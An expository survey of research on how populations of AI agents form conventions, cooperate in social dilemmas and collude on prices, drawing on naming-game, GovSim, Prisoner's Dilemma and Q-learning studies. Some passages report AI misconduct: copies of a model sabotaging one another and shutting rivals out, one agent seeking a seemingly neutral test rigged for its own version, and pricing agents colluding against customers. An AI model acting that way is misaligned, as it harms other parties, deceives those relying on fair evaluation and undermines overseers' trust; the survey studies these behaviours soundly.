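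Anagnou and Salge conclude that above this size the regularity is no longer a norm in their sense, because repeated runs cannot reach different outcomes. Lewis's definition is less strict and requires only that the other option would also have held if everyone had adopted it. Flint and colleagues found that it would in some cases, so the winning word in those cases is still a convention, though a predictable one. In other cases the weaker word is unstable. For example, a population of Llama 3.1 agents abandons Q unprompted.

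#### Do the models know the game?

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) object that the models may be repeating results from their training text. They showed the rules to 14 models, ten times each. Most recognised a coordination game, and most said that after a success the best move is to repeat it. Barrie and Törnberg also point out that the simulation code discards other names after a match, which would make convergence trivial.

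In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues defend the discarding rule as a standard part of the game. The later study by Flint and colleagues gives a better answer, because populations still converged under its published update rule, which only adds the latest meeting to an agent's memory and drops the oldest.

The reply notes that every model tested responded as if it had a single partner. The models recommend sticking with the first name that works, but agents that did this would help keep the population divided, since different pairs start with different names. Prior knowledge of the game also doesn't explain why a committed minority can overturn a consensus, or why Llama 3.1 abandons one. Barrie and Törnberg's point does hold for the agents' attempts to match. The prompt rewards matching and the models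 can act on that, so the experiments give little evidence of whether agents would look for a convention without a reward.

### Who meets whom

In all these experiments, any agent could meet any other. When people played the naming game in 2015, they reached a global convention when anyone could meet anyone, but not when each person could meet only a few fixed neighbours. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed up to 100,000 simulated agents on networks, using choice probabilities recorded from four models. Most populations still agreed, but those on the sparsest networks took up to 12 times as long.

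The position of the committed agents mattered more than the shape of the network. In populations of 10,000 where a few agents had many connections, the median critical mass was 3 per cent when the committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16 per cent when they were placed at random, and 35 per cent when they held the least-connected positions. Someone can therefore change the convention by placing committed agents where many others will meet them, without hacking any agent or altering any message.

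### A thousand agents, without a reward

In August 2026, news reports such as *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) described large groups of agents reaching agreement with no reward for it. The reports were based on *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), which *Science Advances* published in 2026. Half the agents in a group start with one of two meaningless options, and half with the other. The software picks one agent at a time, shows it a list of all the others with their current options, and asks which option it wants to support. The agents have no memory, and the prompt contains no instruction to agree.

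De Marzo and colleagues tested ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. Let *m* be the share of agents supporting the first option minus the share supporting the second. For every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, the probability that an agent picks the first option is close to

*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(β*m*) + 1],

where β, the "majority force", measures how strongly the model follows the majority. Suppose 60 per cent support the first option, so *m* is 0.2. If β is 1, an agent picks that option about 60 per cent of the time, and the lead does not grow. If β is 3.75, it does so 82 per cent of the time, and the lead grows quickly.

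Unanimity requires more than a growing lead. Even when everyone agrees, an agent departs from the consensus with a probability of about *e*^(−2β). A group of *N* agents will average less than one such departure per round only if β is above roughly half the natural logarithm of *N*, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models β also falls as the group grows, so there is a size beyond which agreement becomes extremely unlikely. De Marzo and colleagues put this size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet it lies above 1,000, the largest size they tested. The results for the largest sizes rest on little data. In the 2025 preprint, GPT-4 Turbo's time to agree at 1,000 agents comes from a single run, and Claude's limit is inferred from its measured β.

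A shared preference cannot explain this agreement, because the software randomly swapped the names of the two options during the simulation. A model biased towards the letter k would support each side half the time. Swapping names controls only for mild preferences, and it failed when the options were "yes" and "no" because the models' preference for "yes" was too strong. An inability to count does not explain the size limit either, since GPT-3.5 Turbo could not reach agreement among 50 agents but found the more common letter in a list of 201 with 97 per cent accuracy. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) nevertheless attributes the limit to perception, because the limit exists only if a model's response to the majority weakens as the list gets longer.

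That would explain why larger groups fail here but not in the naming game, where an agent reads about five meetings however many agents there are. The thousand agents also had an easier task in one respect, because each could see what everyone else had chosen. Their agreement is not quite a convention in Lewis's sense, because an agent that chose the other option would have lost nothing. Its only reason to match was the model's own tendency to follow a majority.

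Agreement is also less reliable with more than two options. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of agents to settle on a number when no agent preferred one number over another. The groups often failed even when every agent was honest, and larger groups failed more often. Most failures were timeouts and stalled discussions rather than agreement on a bad value.

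## Cooperation when each agent gains by defecting

Conventions need no enforcement because an agent that breaks one alone is worse off. Many useful arrangements lack this protection. If all the fishers on a lake keep to a small catch, the fish last, but each one earns more by catching extra. Game theorists call this a social dilemma. *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (Galan and Izquierdo, 2005) gives the standard definition, in which each agent is better off defecting whatever the others do, yet everyone prefers universal cooperation to universal defection.

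The two-player version is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which the two sellers in the pricing market faced. Robert Axelrod used these payoffs in his tournaments, with the row player's points first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a dilemma, an agent gains by defecting even if it is certain that the other will cooperate. In the table, it gains 2 points. In a coordination problem, an agent that is certain of the others' cooperation should cooperate too, just as a driver who is certain that everyone else will keep left should keep left. An agreement can therefore settle a coordination problem, but in a dilemma each side still has a reason to break the agreement. Cooperation can harm outsiders, as when sellers keep prices high at their buyers' expense.

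### Axelrod's tournaments

For the first tournament, around 1980, Axelrod received 14 programs from economists, psychologists, mathematicians, political scientists and sociologists, and added one that chose its moves at random. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program and against a copy of itself. The program with the most total points won, regardless of how many opponents it had outscored in individual matches.

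The winner was tit for tat, a very short program that Anatol Rapoport submitted. It cooperates in the first round and then repeats whatever its opponent did in the round before. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament with 62 entries. Tit for tat won again, although the entrants knew it had won the first.

Tit for tat cannot outscore its opponent in a match, because it never defects more often than the opponent has. Against a program that always defects, it loses the first round and defects in every later one, so it finishes a 200-round match with 199 points to the opponent's 204. It won the tournaments because it earned 3 points in every round with any program that was never the first to defect, while the aggressive programs did badly against one another. Trying to exploit it also lowered a program's score. A program that defects every other round averages 2.5 points a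 round against tit for tat, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating.

This success depends on which other programs enter. Suppose a tournament with the same rules as the first has only three entrants: tit for tat, a program that always cooperates and a program that always defects. The table shows their total points before and after a second copy of tit for tat joins.

| Program | One tit for tat | Two tit for tats |
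|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 1,399 | 1,999 each |
| Always defect | 1,404 | 1,608 |
| Always cooperate | 1,200 | 1,800 |

The defector wins the smaller tournament because it scores 1,000 points against the program that never retaliates. When a second tit-for-tat program enters, the defector comes last.

Axelrod noticed the same sensitivity in his own results. A program called tit for two tats, which defects only after its opponent defects twice in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had submitted it. Someone did submit it to the second, where it came 24th because some of the new programs exploited the fact that it ignores single defections. A program that defects every other round, for example, averages 4 points per round against it.

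Mistakes also change the ranking. If two copies of tit for tat are cooperating and one defects by accident, the other retaliates and they begin taking turns defecting, which earns each an average of 2.5 points a round. Another mistake may restore cooperation or leave both defecting. If mistakes are rare but keep happening, the long-run average is 2.25 points a round, the same as if both players tossed coins. In 1992, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated evolving populations in which players made errors. Tit for tat was eventually replaced by a more generous rule, which forgives about one defection in three with Axelrod's payoffs.

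### Punishing those who fail to punish

In a large group, an agent that stops cooperating to punish one defector hurts everybody. In a 1986 model, Axelrod let agents punish individual defectors instead. Each of 20 agents gets a chance to defect, which earns it 3 points and lowers every other agent's score by 1. Everyone gets 0 if nobody defects, but if all 20 do, each agent gains 3 and loses 19, for a total of −16.

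For each chance to defect, the simulation draws a random number *S* between 0 and 1, which is the probability that any given agent will see the defection. An agent defects if its "boldness" is greater than *S*. An agent that sees a defection punishes it with a probability equal to its "vengefulness". When this happens, the defector loses 9 points and the punisher loses 2. After every four rounds, the most successful agents leave two offspring and the least successful leave none, with occasional mutations in both traits.

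Punishment creates a second dilemma, because the whole group benefits from it but only the punisher bears the burden. Agents that leave punishment to others tend to do better, so vengefulness falls and boldness rises. Axelrod's five runs, of 100 generations each, ended in three ways, but he concluded that the norm against defecting would usually collapse. Galan and Izquierdo later confirmed this with 1,000 much longer runs.

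Axelrod's remedy was a metanorm, a norm of punishing anyone who sees a defection and doesn't punish it. This punishment lowered payoffs by the same amounts as punishing a defector, and the same vengefulness trait governed both. The norm against defection became established in all five runs, and Axelrod concluded that metanorms can prevent defection if the starting conditions are favourable enough.

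Galan and Izquierdo rebuilt this model too and ran it 1,000 times, for up to a million generations. After 100 generations nearly every run had established the norm, as Axelrod reported. But in the long run the norm usually collapsed, regardless of the starting conditions.

The norm weakens once agents are timid, because they then defect only when they are unlikely to be seen, and anyone who fails to punish is unlikely to be seen either. An agent that ignores a defection saves 2 points but risks losing 9 for each of 18 possible witnesses, each of whom sees it with probability *S*. If the others always punish, its expected loss is 162*S*, so ignoring the defection is the better choice when *S* is below about 1.2 per cent. If they punish only a tenth of the time, the threshold rises to about 12 per cent, so each fall in vengefulness makes the next one more likely. When nobody defects, vengefulness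 has no effect on anyone's payoff and can drift downwards by chance. A bold mutant may then face little punishment.

Galan and Izquierdo also changed one assumption at a time.

| Change to the metanorms model | What happened to the norm |
|---|---|
| Mutations a tenth as frequent | Collapsed much sooner, and collapse was more lasting |
| Punishing non-punishers costs both sides a tenth as much | Collapsed quickly |
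| Parents chosen by comparing random pairs of agents | Collapsed in nearly every run |
| Defecting earns 10 points instead of 3 | Held in almost all runs |

The same mechanism explains the surprising last result. A larger temptation makes agents somewhat bolder, so others see more defections and catch more of those who fail to punish.

Axelrod was right about the first hundred generations, but his runs could not show that the norm would last. Galan and Izquierdo point out that the computing power for their test did not exist in 1986. The model also assumes that agents who punish defectors are equally willing to punish non-punishers. Without that assumption, agents could obey the norm, leave enforcement to others and do better than those who punish.

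### GovSim's shared lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) puts language models into a social dilemma called GovSim. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose their catches, the software reveals them, and the agents discuss what to do next. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the fishery collapses. Two other versions, with a pasture and a polluted river, use the same arithmetic.

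From a full lake, the group can take 50 tons a month indefinitely, which is 10 tons per agent. If each agent takes 12 tons instead, the remaining 40 tons grow to 80. After another month at 12 tons each, 20 tons are left and grow to 40, and in the third month the agents take everything. Each agent has then caught 32 tons, compared with the 120 tons it would catch in a year at 10 tons a month.

All the agents in a run used the same model, and each model had 15 runs. GPT-4o kept the resource going for all 12 months in eight of its runs, Claude 3 Opus in seven, GPT-4 Turbo in six, Qwen-110B in three and GPT-4 in one. Eight other models never did. All these models are now obsolete.

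Piatti and colleagues then removed the discussions for the four most successful models, and the agents overused the resource by 22 per cent more. When the agents could talk, they usually agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable one, though nothing forced them to respect it. Just over half of their remarks were negotiation, and only about 1 per cent were excuses or punishments. Under Axelrod's definition, a norm exists only if the group often punishes those who break it, so these groups were relying on something other than a norm in his sense.

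Selfishness may not have been the main cause of the collapses. Even an agent that cares only about its own total catch has a reason to preserve the lake if the others do too. When Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a catch outside a group, none chose a sustainable amount more than 30 per cent of the time. In another test, they added a sentence to each agent's memory stating how much everyone could take before the resource began to shrink. Groups then survived four months longer on average. The researchers describe this as "what if everybody did that?" moral reasoning, but the sentence also gives the agents the answer to a calculation that many of them got wrong. Telling agents the sustainable total without mentioning what everyone should do would help separate the two explanations.

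Adding a deliberately selfish agent to a group of four GPT-4o agents did lower the survival rate, from 53.3 to 33.3 per cent. The newcomer joined after three months, with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. In one of the successful runs, it took a large catch at first and then reduced it after the others talked to it.

### Newer models at the lake

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested eight newer models in a harsher version of the fishery. Each agent needs 7 units of fish a round, from its catch or savings, and drops out permanently if it falls short. The results are therefore not directly comparable with those from 2024.

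| Model | Runs in which all five agents survived | Average rounds completed, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 5 of 5 | 12.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 4 of 5 | 10.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 3 of 5 | 12.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 3 of 5 | 11.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 5 | 11.0 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 3 of 5 | 8.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0 of 5 | 12.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 5 | 2.6 |

The two lowest-ranked models failed in opposite ways. Haiku's agents overfished in every round, while Mistral Large's agents never overfished but mostly starved with fish still in the lake.

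GPT-5.4 Mini's perfect score may also be less impressive than it looks, because the survival requirement may have given the agents a safe number to choose. Its groups caught exactly 70 per cent of the sustainable maximum, with no inequality, as they would if every agent took only the 7 units it needed. When Rehm made the lake shrink until it could no longer supply 35 units a round, none of this model's ten groups lasted 12 rounds.

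Rehm also let agents write laws as short programs and vote on them. Approved laws could cap catches, move savings between agents or expel a member. In the lake that never shrank, the share of runs in which nobody starved rose from 52.5 to 75 per cent across the eight models. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. When the lake could not feed five agents, laws made almost no difference. Agents often proposed to expel someone and then voted the proposal down. In a controlled test, the same expulsion law passed 8 per cent of the time when the ballot named the victim and 55 per cent when the expulsion would happen later, to an unnamed member.

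Agents running on a recent model can still do badly when they cannot communicate. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran the original GovSim scenarios this way with a Qwen3.5 model. The resource lasted an average of 26.5 per cent of the 12 rounds, or about three rounds. Asking each agent to predict the others' actions raised the figure only to 32.2 per cent. Yuan and colleagues explain that an agent that expects the others to harvest tries to harvest first. Asking agents to work out from their shared situation how to divide the resource, and then to take only their own share, raised the figure to 85.2 per cent. This helps because identical agents reasoning this way tend to arrive at the same division.

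*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably produce cooperation, and in which capable models failed to coordinate even when they would have lost nothing by doing so.

### Too little forgiveness, and no turn-taking

Two-player games make it easier to see how an agent responds to its partner. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and four other models, all now obsolete, play many such games for ten rounds each. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each player got 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 10 and its partner got nothing.

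Two copies of GPT-4 cooperated in every round. But when GPT-4 played against a program that defected only in the first round, GPT-4 defected in every round after that. Tit for tat would have cooperated again from the third round.

GPT-4 gained by continuing to defect. It scored 90 points, whereas it would have scored 72 if it had cooperated throughout. Its partner got 10 instead of 82. The partner was a program that never retaliated, so defecting against it was the best strategy. Continuing to defect is a failure only if the aim is a good joint result, or if the partner might retaliate. When the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes made mistakes, GPT-4 did start cooperating again.

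GPT-4's inflexibility lowered its own score in another game, the Battle of the Sexes, where players gain by coordinating but prefer different outcomes. If both choose football, one gets 10 points and the other 7. If both choose ballet, the rewards are reversed, and if they choose differently, both get nothing. People often solve this by taking turns. Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a program that alternated between the two options, but GPT-4 chose its preferred option every time. The choices matched in only half the rounds, so GPT-4 earned 50 points instead of the 85 it could have earned by alternating too.

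When asked, GPT-4 correctly predicted the program's moves from the fifth round onwards. It began to alternate when prompted to predict the other player's move before choosing its own. The same change to the prompt improved coordination when 195 people played against GPT-4.

Later models varied in this game. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly by the end of the repeated games, while Llama 3.1 405B still mostly failed to coordinate.

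Models vary even more in social dilemmas. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models and found cooperation rates ranging from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Opus behaved much like tit for tat, cooperating 92.8 per cent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5 per cent after a defection. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated only 0.3 per cent of the time after a defection. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated somewhat more often after a defection than after cooperation, the reverse of tit for tat.

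### Identical agents and incompatible instructions

In Anthropic's repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, identical agents that could talk to one another cooperated at first, then all defected at once, which sharply reduced their total reward. Anthropic does not report the payoffs or the number of rounds, so it is unclear whether the agents were anticipating the end of the game. If they were, identical agents would be likely to pick the same moment to defect. But two agents that always make the same choice both do better by cooperating, so their similarity could have been a reason to keep cooperating if they had recognised it.

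In another experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of a model incompatible instructions to rewrite the same piece of software, each in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. The agents soon took one another's work for deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage it. Over four hours, the conflict could end with one agent shutting the others out, all but one giving up, or a truce.

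Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model. Most runs with the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98 per cent of runs with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Anthropic gives no figure for withdrawals. In many truces the agents explained their conflicting instructions, repaired the damage and asked a human to decide. Some Mythos runs reached a truce after one agent had shut out the others and then reversed this.

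The experiment differs from a Prisoner's Dilemma because the three agents could not all carry out their instructions. A truce meant that at least two of them had to give up their assigned task or leave the choice to someone else. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to compare the speed of their versions, and the losers accepted the result. In its reasoning, one agent looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour its own version.

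### Expected reciprocity or trained disposition?

Programs in Axelrod's tournaments benefited from cooperating because other programs could retaliate against a defection in later rounds. A language model may cooperate for the same reason, or because its training inclined it to, even when no other agent can retaliate.

The last round of a game with a known length offers a partial test, because defecting in that round can't be punished later. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth. This is what we would expect if it cooperated because it expected reciprocity. Against tit for tat, for example, the most profitable plan is to cooperate for nine rounds and then defect. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 56.9 per cent of the time in the last round, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for people in similar experiments. Affonso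 suggests that the model's training may have made cooperation a goal in itself, but acknowledges that the model may not reason backwards from the end of the game.

Opus may also have cooperated in the final round out of a habit of returning favours. A program that copies its opponent's last move ignores when the game ends, so it cooperates in the final round if its opponent cooperated in the one before. If about 59 per cent of Opus's opponents had cooperated in the ninth round, its usual response rates would produce 56.9 per cent cooperation in the tenth. The result is evidence that Opus does not cooperate only to avoid retaliation, but it does not show whether the cause is general goodwill or a habit of returning favours. It also combines several games and opponents, with only one trial of each pairing.

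A better experiment would vary the probability of another round. Using Axelrod's payoffs, researchers could tell the model this probability and that its opponent will cooperate until the first defection and always defect afterwards. Defecting has the higher expected payoff if the probability is below one half, and cooperating does if it is above. An agent that cooperates because it expects reciprocity should therefore defect at 10 per cent and cooperate at 90, while an agent with a trained disposition to cooperate should cooperate at both. Akata and colleagues varied the probability of another round for GPT-4 and found that its behaviour did not change, nor did it change in a known last round.

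Researchers could distinguish goodwill from returning favours by fixing all the opponent's moves in advance and telling the model that its choices cannot change them. An agent that returns favours would still cooperate after cooperation and defect after defection, while one with unconditional goodwill would cooperate after both. An agent that cares only about its own points would always defect.

Why an agent cooperates matters to anyone who relies on it to do so. An agent that cooperates to avoid retaliation may cheat in its last deal with a partner. A trained disposition to cooperate avoids that problem, but an update may remove it. Affonso measured 50.3 per cent cooperation for GPT-4o Mini and 6.3 per cent for the later GPT-5 Mini, so a firm that switched to the newer model could lose the cooperation it expected.

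## Collusion among learning algorithms

Sellers that all keep their prices high are cooperating at their customers' expense. They may do this by agreement, as in a cartel, or through tacit collusion, without agreeing or communicating. In tacit collusion, each seller prices above the one-round Nash equilibrium because it expects the others to respond to a price cut in a way that would leave it worse off.

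High prices alone are therefore not proof of collusion. In 2008, Waltman and Kaymak let Q-learners choose how much to produce. The programs produced less than in equilibrium, which raises prices, and Waltman and Kaymak called this collusion. Calvano and colleagues point out that output fell even further when the programs had no memory and maximized only the current round's profit. A program without memory can't punish a rival for an earlier price cut, so those high prices probably came from a failure to find the best strategy.

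Some researchers still use "collusion" for the outcome alone. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) applies "algorithmic collusion" to any price above the competitive level, while acknowledging the narrower meaning. The cause of high prices matters in practice. If prices are high because a firm's program misses easy profits, the firm will probably replace it. A rule against punishing price cuts won't lower those prices, because they don't depend on punishment.

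### The logit market

Most of this research uses the market that Calvano and colleagues built for Q-learners and that Fish and colleagues later reused for language models. The sales calculation for Fish's two sellers is one case of a general formula, in which seller *i*'s share of all possible sales is

*q*ᵢ = *e*^((*a* − *p*ᵢ)/μ) / [Σⱼ *e*^((*a* − *p*ⱼ)/μ) + *e*^(*a*₀/μ)].

Here *p*ᵢ is the seller's price, *a* is the quality of each product and *a*₀ is the appeal of buying nothing. The sum runs over all sellers, and μ sets how readily customers switch. Economists call this form of demand "logit". The usual values are *a* = 2, *a*₀ = 0 and μ = 0.25, and each unit costs $1 to make. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) keeps these values but has four sellers instead of two.

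| | Two sellers | Four sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium price | $1.47 | $1.33 |
| Price that maximises joint profit | $1.92 | $2.05 |
| Profit per seller at the Nash price | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Profit per seller at the joint maximum | 0.34 | 0.20 |

The profits are in dollars per potential customer. With four sellers, the Nash price is lower and the sellers have more to gain from collusion, about two and a half times the Nash profit.

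### How patient the sellers must be

In the earlier example with two prices, sellers could sustain the high price by planning to charge the low one permanently after any seller cut its price. Game theorists call this plan a grim trigger. The condition for it to work can be stated generally. Let *M* be each seller's profit at the joint maximum, *N* its profit at the Nash price, and *D* its profit in the round when it undercuts the others. As before, δ is the discount factor.

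A seller that never cuts earns *M* in every round, which is worth *M*/(1 − δ) in total. A seller that cuts earns *D* once and *N* from then on. Holding the price is at least as good when

*M*/(1 − δ) ≥ *D* + δ*N*/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (*D* − *M*)/(*D* − *N*).

In the four-seller market, *M* is 0.20 and *N* is 0.08. Lee calculates that if one seller cuts its price to $1.50 while the others hold theirs, that seller earns 0.34 and the others' earnings drop to 0.08 each. The threshold for this cut is (0.34 − 0.20)/(0.34 − 0.08) = 0.14/0.26, or about 0.54.

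The plan has to deter even the most profitable price cut. By the demand formula, that is a cut to about $1.61, which earns 0.355 and raises the threshold to about 0.56, compared with about 0.4 for two sellers. Collusion is harder with four sellers than with two because a seller that cuts its price can take customers from three rivals instead of one.

The condition must also hold for each seller separately, so one impatient seller is enough to break the arrangement. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) add in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that unequal access to data raises the threshold, because a seller that cannot reliably detect price cuts cannot credibly threaten to punish them.

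Real firms could meet the condition easily. If a firm values next year's profit at 95 per cent of this year's and changes its prices daily, its δ is about 0.9999. But the condition shows only that high prices can be an equilibrium. Pricing programs still have to reach that equilibrium without exchanging messages.

### The collusion index

To compare markets, researchers put profits on a common scale:

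collusion index = (average profit per seller − *N*)/(*M* − *N*).

The index is 0 at the Nash profit (0.08 per seller) and 1 at the joint maximum (0.20 per seller). If the four sellers earn 0.14 each, the index is (0.14 − 0.08)/(0.20 − 0.08) = 0.5.

Prices that are too high also lower the index. If all four sellers charge $3, most customers buy nothing, each seller earns about 0.034, and the index is about −0.4 even though the price is far above the Nash level. Lee therefore also reports a version based on prices. Neither version distinguishes punishment from other causes of high prices.

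### How a Q-learner updates its table

Let *Q*(*s*, *p*) be the entry in a Q-learner's table for price *p* in situation *s*. The correction after each round is then

new *Q*(*s*, *p*) = (1 − α) × old *Q*(*s*, *p*) + α × [π + δ × max *Q*(*s*′, *p*′)].

- π is the profit the program has just received.
- *s*′ is the new situation, and max *Q*(*s*′, *p*′) is the highest entry in that row over all possible prices *p*′.
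- δ is the discount factor.
- α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. At 0 the program never learns, and at 1 it forgets its earlier estimate completely.

A program using this rule can learn that price cuts lower its long-run profit. Suppose α is 0.15 and δ is 0.95, and that holding its price earns the program 0.34 a round, worth 0.34/0.05 = 6.8 in the long run. Its current entry for a certain price cut is 6.6. It tries the cut and earns 0.41, but moves to a row where the best entry is only 6.4, because the rival has usually charged a low price there. The bracket comes to 0.41 + 0.95 × 6.4 = 6.49. The new entry for the cut is 0.85 × 6.6 + 0.15 × 6.49, or about 6.58, which is lower than before even though the cut raised the program's profit for the round.

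The theorem that Q-learning eventually finds the best strategy assumes that the environment follows fixed rules. A rival that is also learning breaks that assumption, so two Q-learners are not guaranteed to settle on fixed strategies, let alone an equilibrium.

### What Calvano and colleagues found

Calvano and colleagues' two sellers were programs that each chose from 15 evenly spaced prices between $1.43 and $1.97. In round *t*, each program picked a price at random with probability *e*^(−β*t*). In the main experiment β was 0.000004, so this probability was 37 per cent after 250,000 rounds and about 2 per cent after a million. The simulation stopped once neither program had changed its preferred price in any of the 225 situations for 100,000 rounds in a row. This took from 400,000 to several million rounds, depending on how much the programs explored.

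They tried 10,000 combinations of α and β and ran each one 1,000 times. For every combination, the average collusion index was between 0.70 and 0.90. In the main experiment it was 0.85, so each seller earned about 0.32 a round instead of 0.22. The two sellers settled on the same constant price in only 28 per cent of runs, while 36 per cent of runs ended in a price cycle, usually one that alternated between two pairs of prices.

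With three sellers the index was 0.64, and with four it was 0.56. In early experiments, groups of four or more human subjects almost never colluded, though some later groups did as well as the programs. When one seller's costs were half the other's, the index was still 0.76. Collusion weakened most when another firm entered and left the market at random. The index then fell below 0.60, and punishments became so mild that price cuts were often profitable.

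#### The evidence for punishment

Calvano and colleagues concluded from two kinds of test that this was real collusion. In the first, they removed the conditions that make punishment possible. When the programs could not remember past prices, the index was only slightly above what the coarse price grid alone could produce. When δ was lowered to 0.35, just below the threshold of 0.4, the index dropped to 0.16, of which up to 0.12 could come from rounding the Nash price up to the nearest available price.

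They then forced one program to cut its price for a single round after both had settled. When both had been charging $1.78, the rival cut its own price to about $1.54 in the next round, whatever the size of the first cut. The program that had been forced to cut also kept its price low. Prices then rose, and in most cases they returned to the old level after five to seven rounds. The program forced to cut lost 3 to 4 per cent of its discounted profits on average, and the cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of runs.

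After a small forced price cut, both sellers' prices fell further than the cut. Calvano and colleagues argue that a punishment would produce this overshoot, but a mechanical drift back to the resting point would not. None of the programs learned a grim trigger, probably because random exploration would soon have set it off and left both sellers stuck at low prices.

### Sellers that take turns

Real pricing programs seldom change their prices at the same moment. In *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, Klein (2020) had two Q-learners take turns setting prices, as some of the foresighted pricing programs of about 2000 did. Each price lasted two rounds. A program set its price based only on its rival's current price, and its update added the profit from both rounds to the value of the next situation. Customers bought from the cheaper seller.

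In Klein's simulations with seven possible prices and 500,000 rounds, 667 of 1,000 runs ended in a collusive equilibrium, meaning that profits were above the competitive level and neither program could gain by changing its strategy. In 241 of these, the programs reached the highest possible joint profit. When Klein forced one program to cut its price in those 241 runs, prices spiralled down and then jumped back up, and the program that made the cut lost money overall.

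When Klein allowed 25 prices instead of seven, hardly any runs ended in equilibrium. Most settled into cycles of slow undercutting and sudden increases, much like those of the myopic sellers in the shopbot model. The same seller raised its price every time, and the other earned more by taking advantage of this. The finer price grid removed most of the collusion in the strict sense, but average prices were still above the competitive level.

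### High prices from poor learning

Several critics argue that Q-learners can keep prices high simply because they have not learned how much they would gain by cutting them. In the two-price market from the beginning of this subject, each seller earns 33.7 if both charge $1.90 and 23.4 if both charge $1.50. Suppose a program that counts only the current round's profit last tried $1.50 when its rival was also charging $1.50, so it has recorded a profit of 23.4 for that price. Now both charge $1.90. Since 33.7 is more than 23.4, the program keeps charging $1.90, even though it would earn 37.4 by cutting its price to $1.50 while its rival stayed at $1.90.

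The program would avoid this mistake if, after every round, it also calculated what each of the other prices would have earned. Against a rival charging $1.90, it would find that $1.50 earns 37.4. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes compared the two ways of learning. When short-sighted programs updated every entry, prices fell to the competitive level. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) cites their work as evidence that Q-learning's high prices come from updating one entry at a time.

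Their result shows that high prices don't require punishment, but it doesn't establish what happened in the experiments of Calvano and colleagues, whose programs had memory and took future profits into account. Such a program would need information about the sales each price would bring in that round and about its rival's later response. Even calculating the sales requires knowledge of demand that a firm may not have.

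Programs can also miss the gain from undercutting because they experiment in parallel. Karsten Hansen, Kanishka Misra and Mallesh Pai studied simple learners that ignored their rivals' prices. Klein explains that these learners tended to try the same prices at the same time when sales contained little random noise. Two such sellers would observe 23.4 at the low price and 33.7 at the high one, but never the 37.4 from undercutting.

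Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin, and separately Arnoud den Boer and colleagues, attribute collusion to too little exploration. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* cites a study in which Q-learners that explored enough did not collude. This seems to conflict with Calvano and colleagues, who found that profits tended to be highest when the programs explored a great deal. Both findings could be right, because their programs eventually stopped exploring, and continued random prices might disrupt collusion that earlier exploration had helped to establish.

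### An audit of the punishment

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (October 2026), Lopes de Moraes and De Losso re-examined the forced price cut. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in the same two-seller market and then switched off learning and exploration, so that each program followed a fixed table. The basic result held. The rival cut its price in 1,013 pairs, and the forced cut was unprofitable in 92 per cent.

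Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then forced one seller to *raise* its price to the joint-profit level. In 960 pairs, the rival responded by cutting its price from about $1.78 to $1.51. This doesn't rule out collusion, even though punishing a price increase seems pointless. As they acknowledge, a strategy in game theory may respond to any departure from the expected price.

The return to high prices is also weaker evidence than it appears. With both tables fixed, each pair of prices leads to only one next pair, so prices must settle at a fixed point or in a loop. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of tables, all 225 starting points led to the same ending, so prices in those markets would return after *any* disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had found something similar in 92 per cent of their runs, and described it as restarting cooperation. Training does contribute something, because with tables of random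 numbers, prices returned to their earlier level only 70 per cent of the time and took nearly three times as long.

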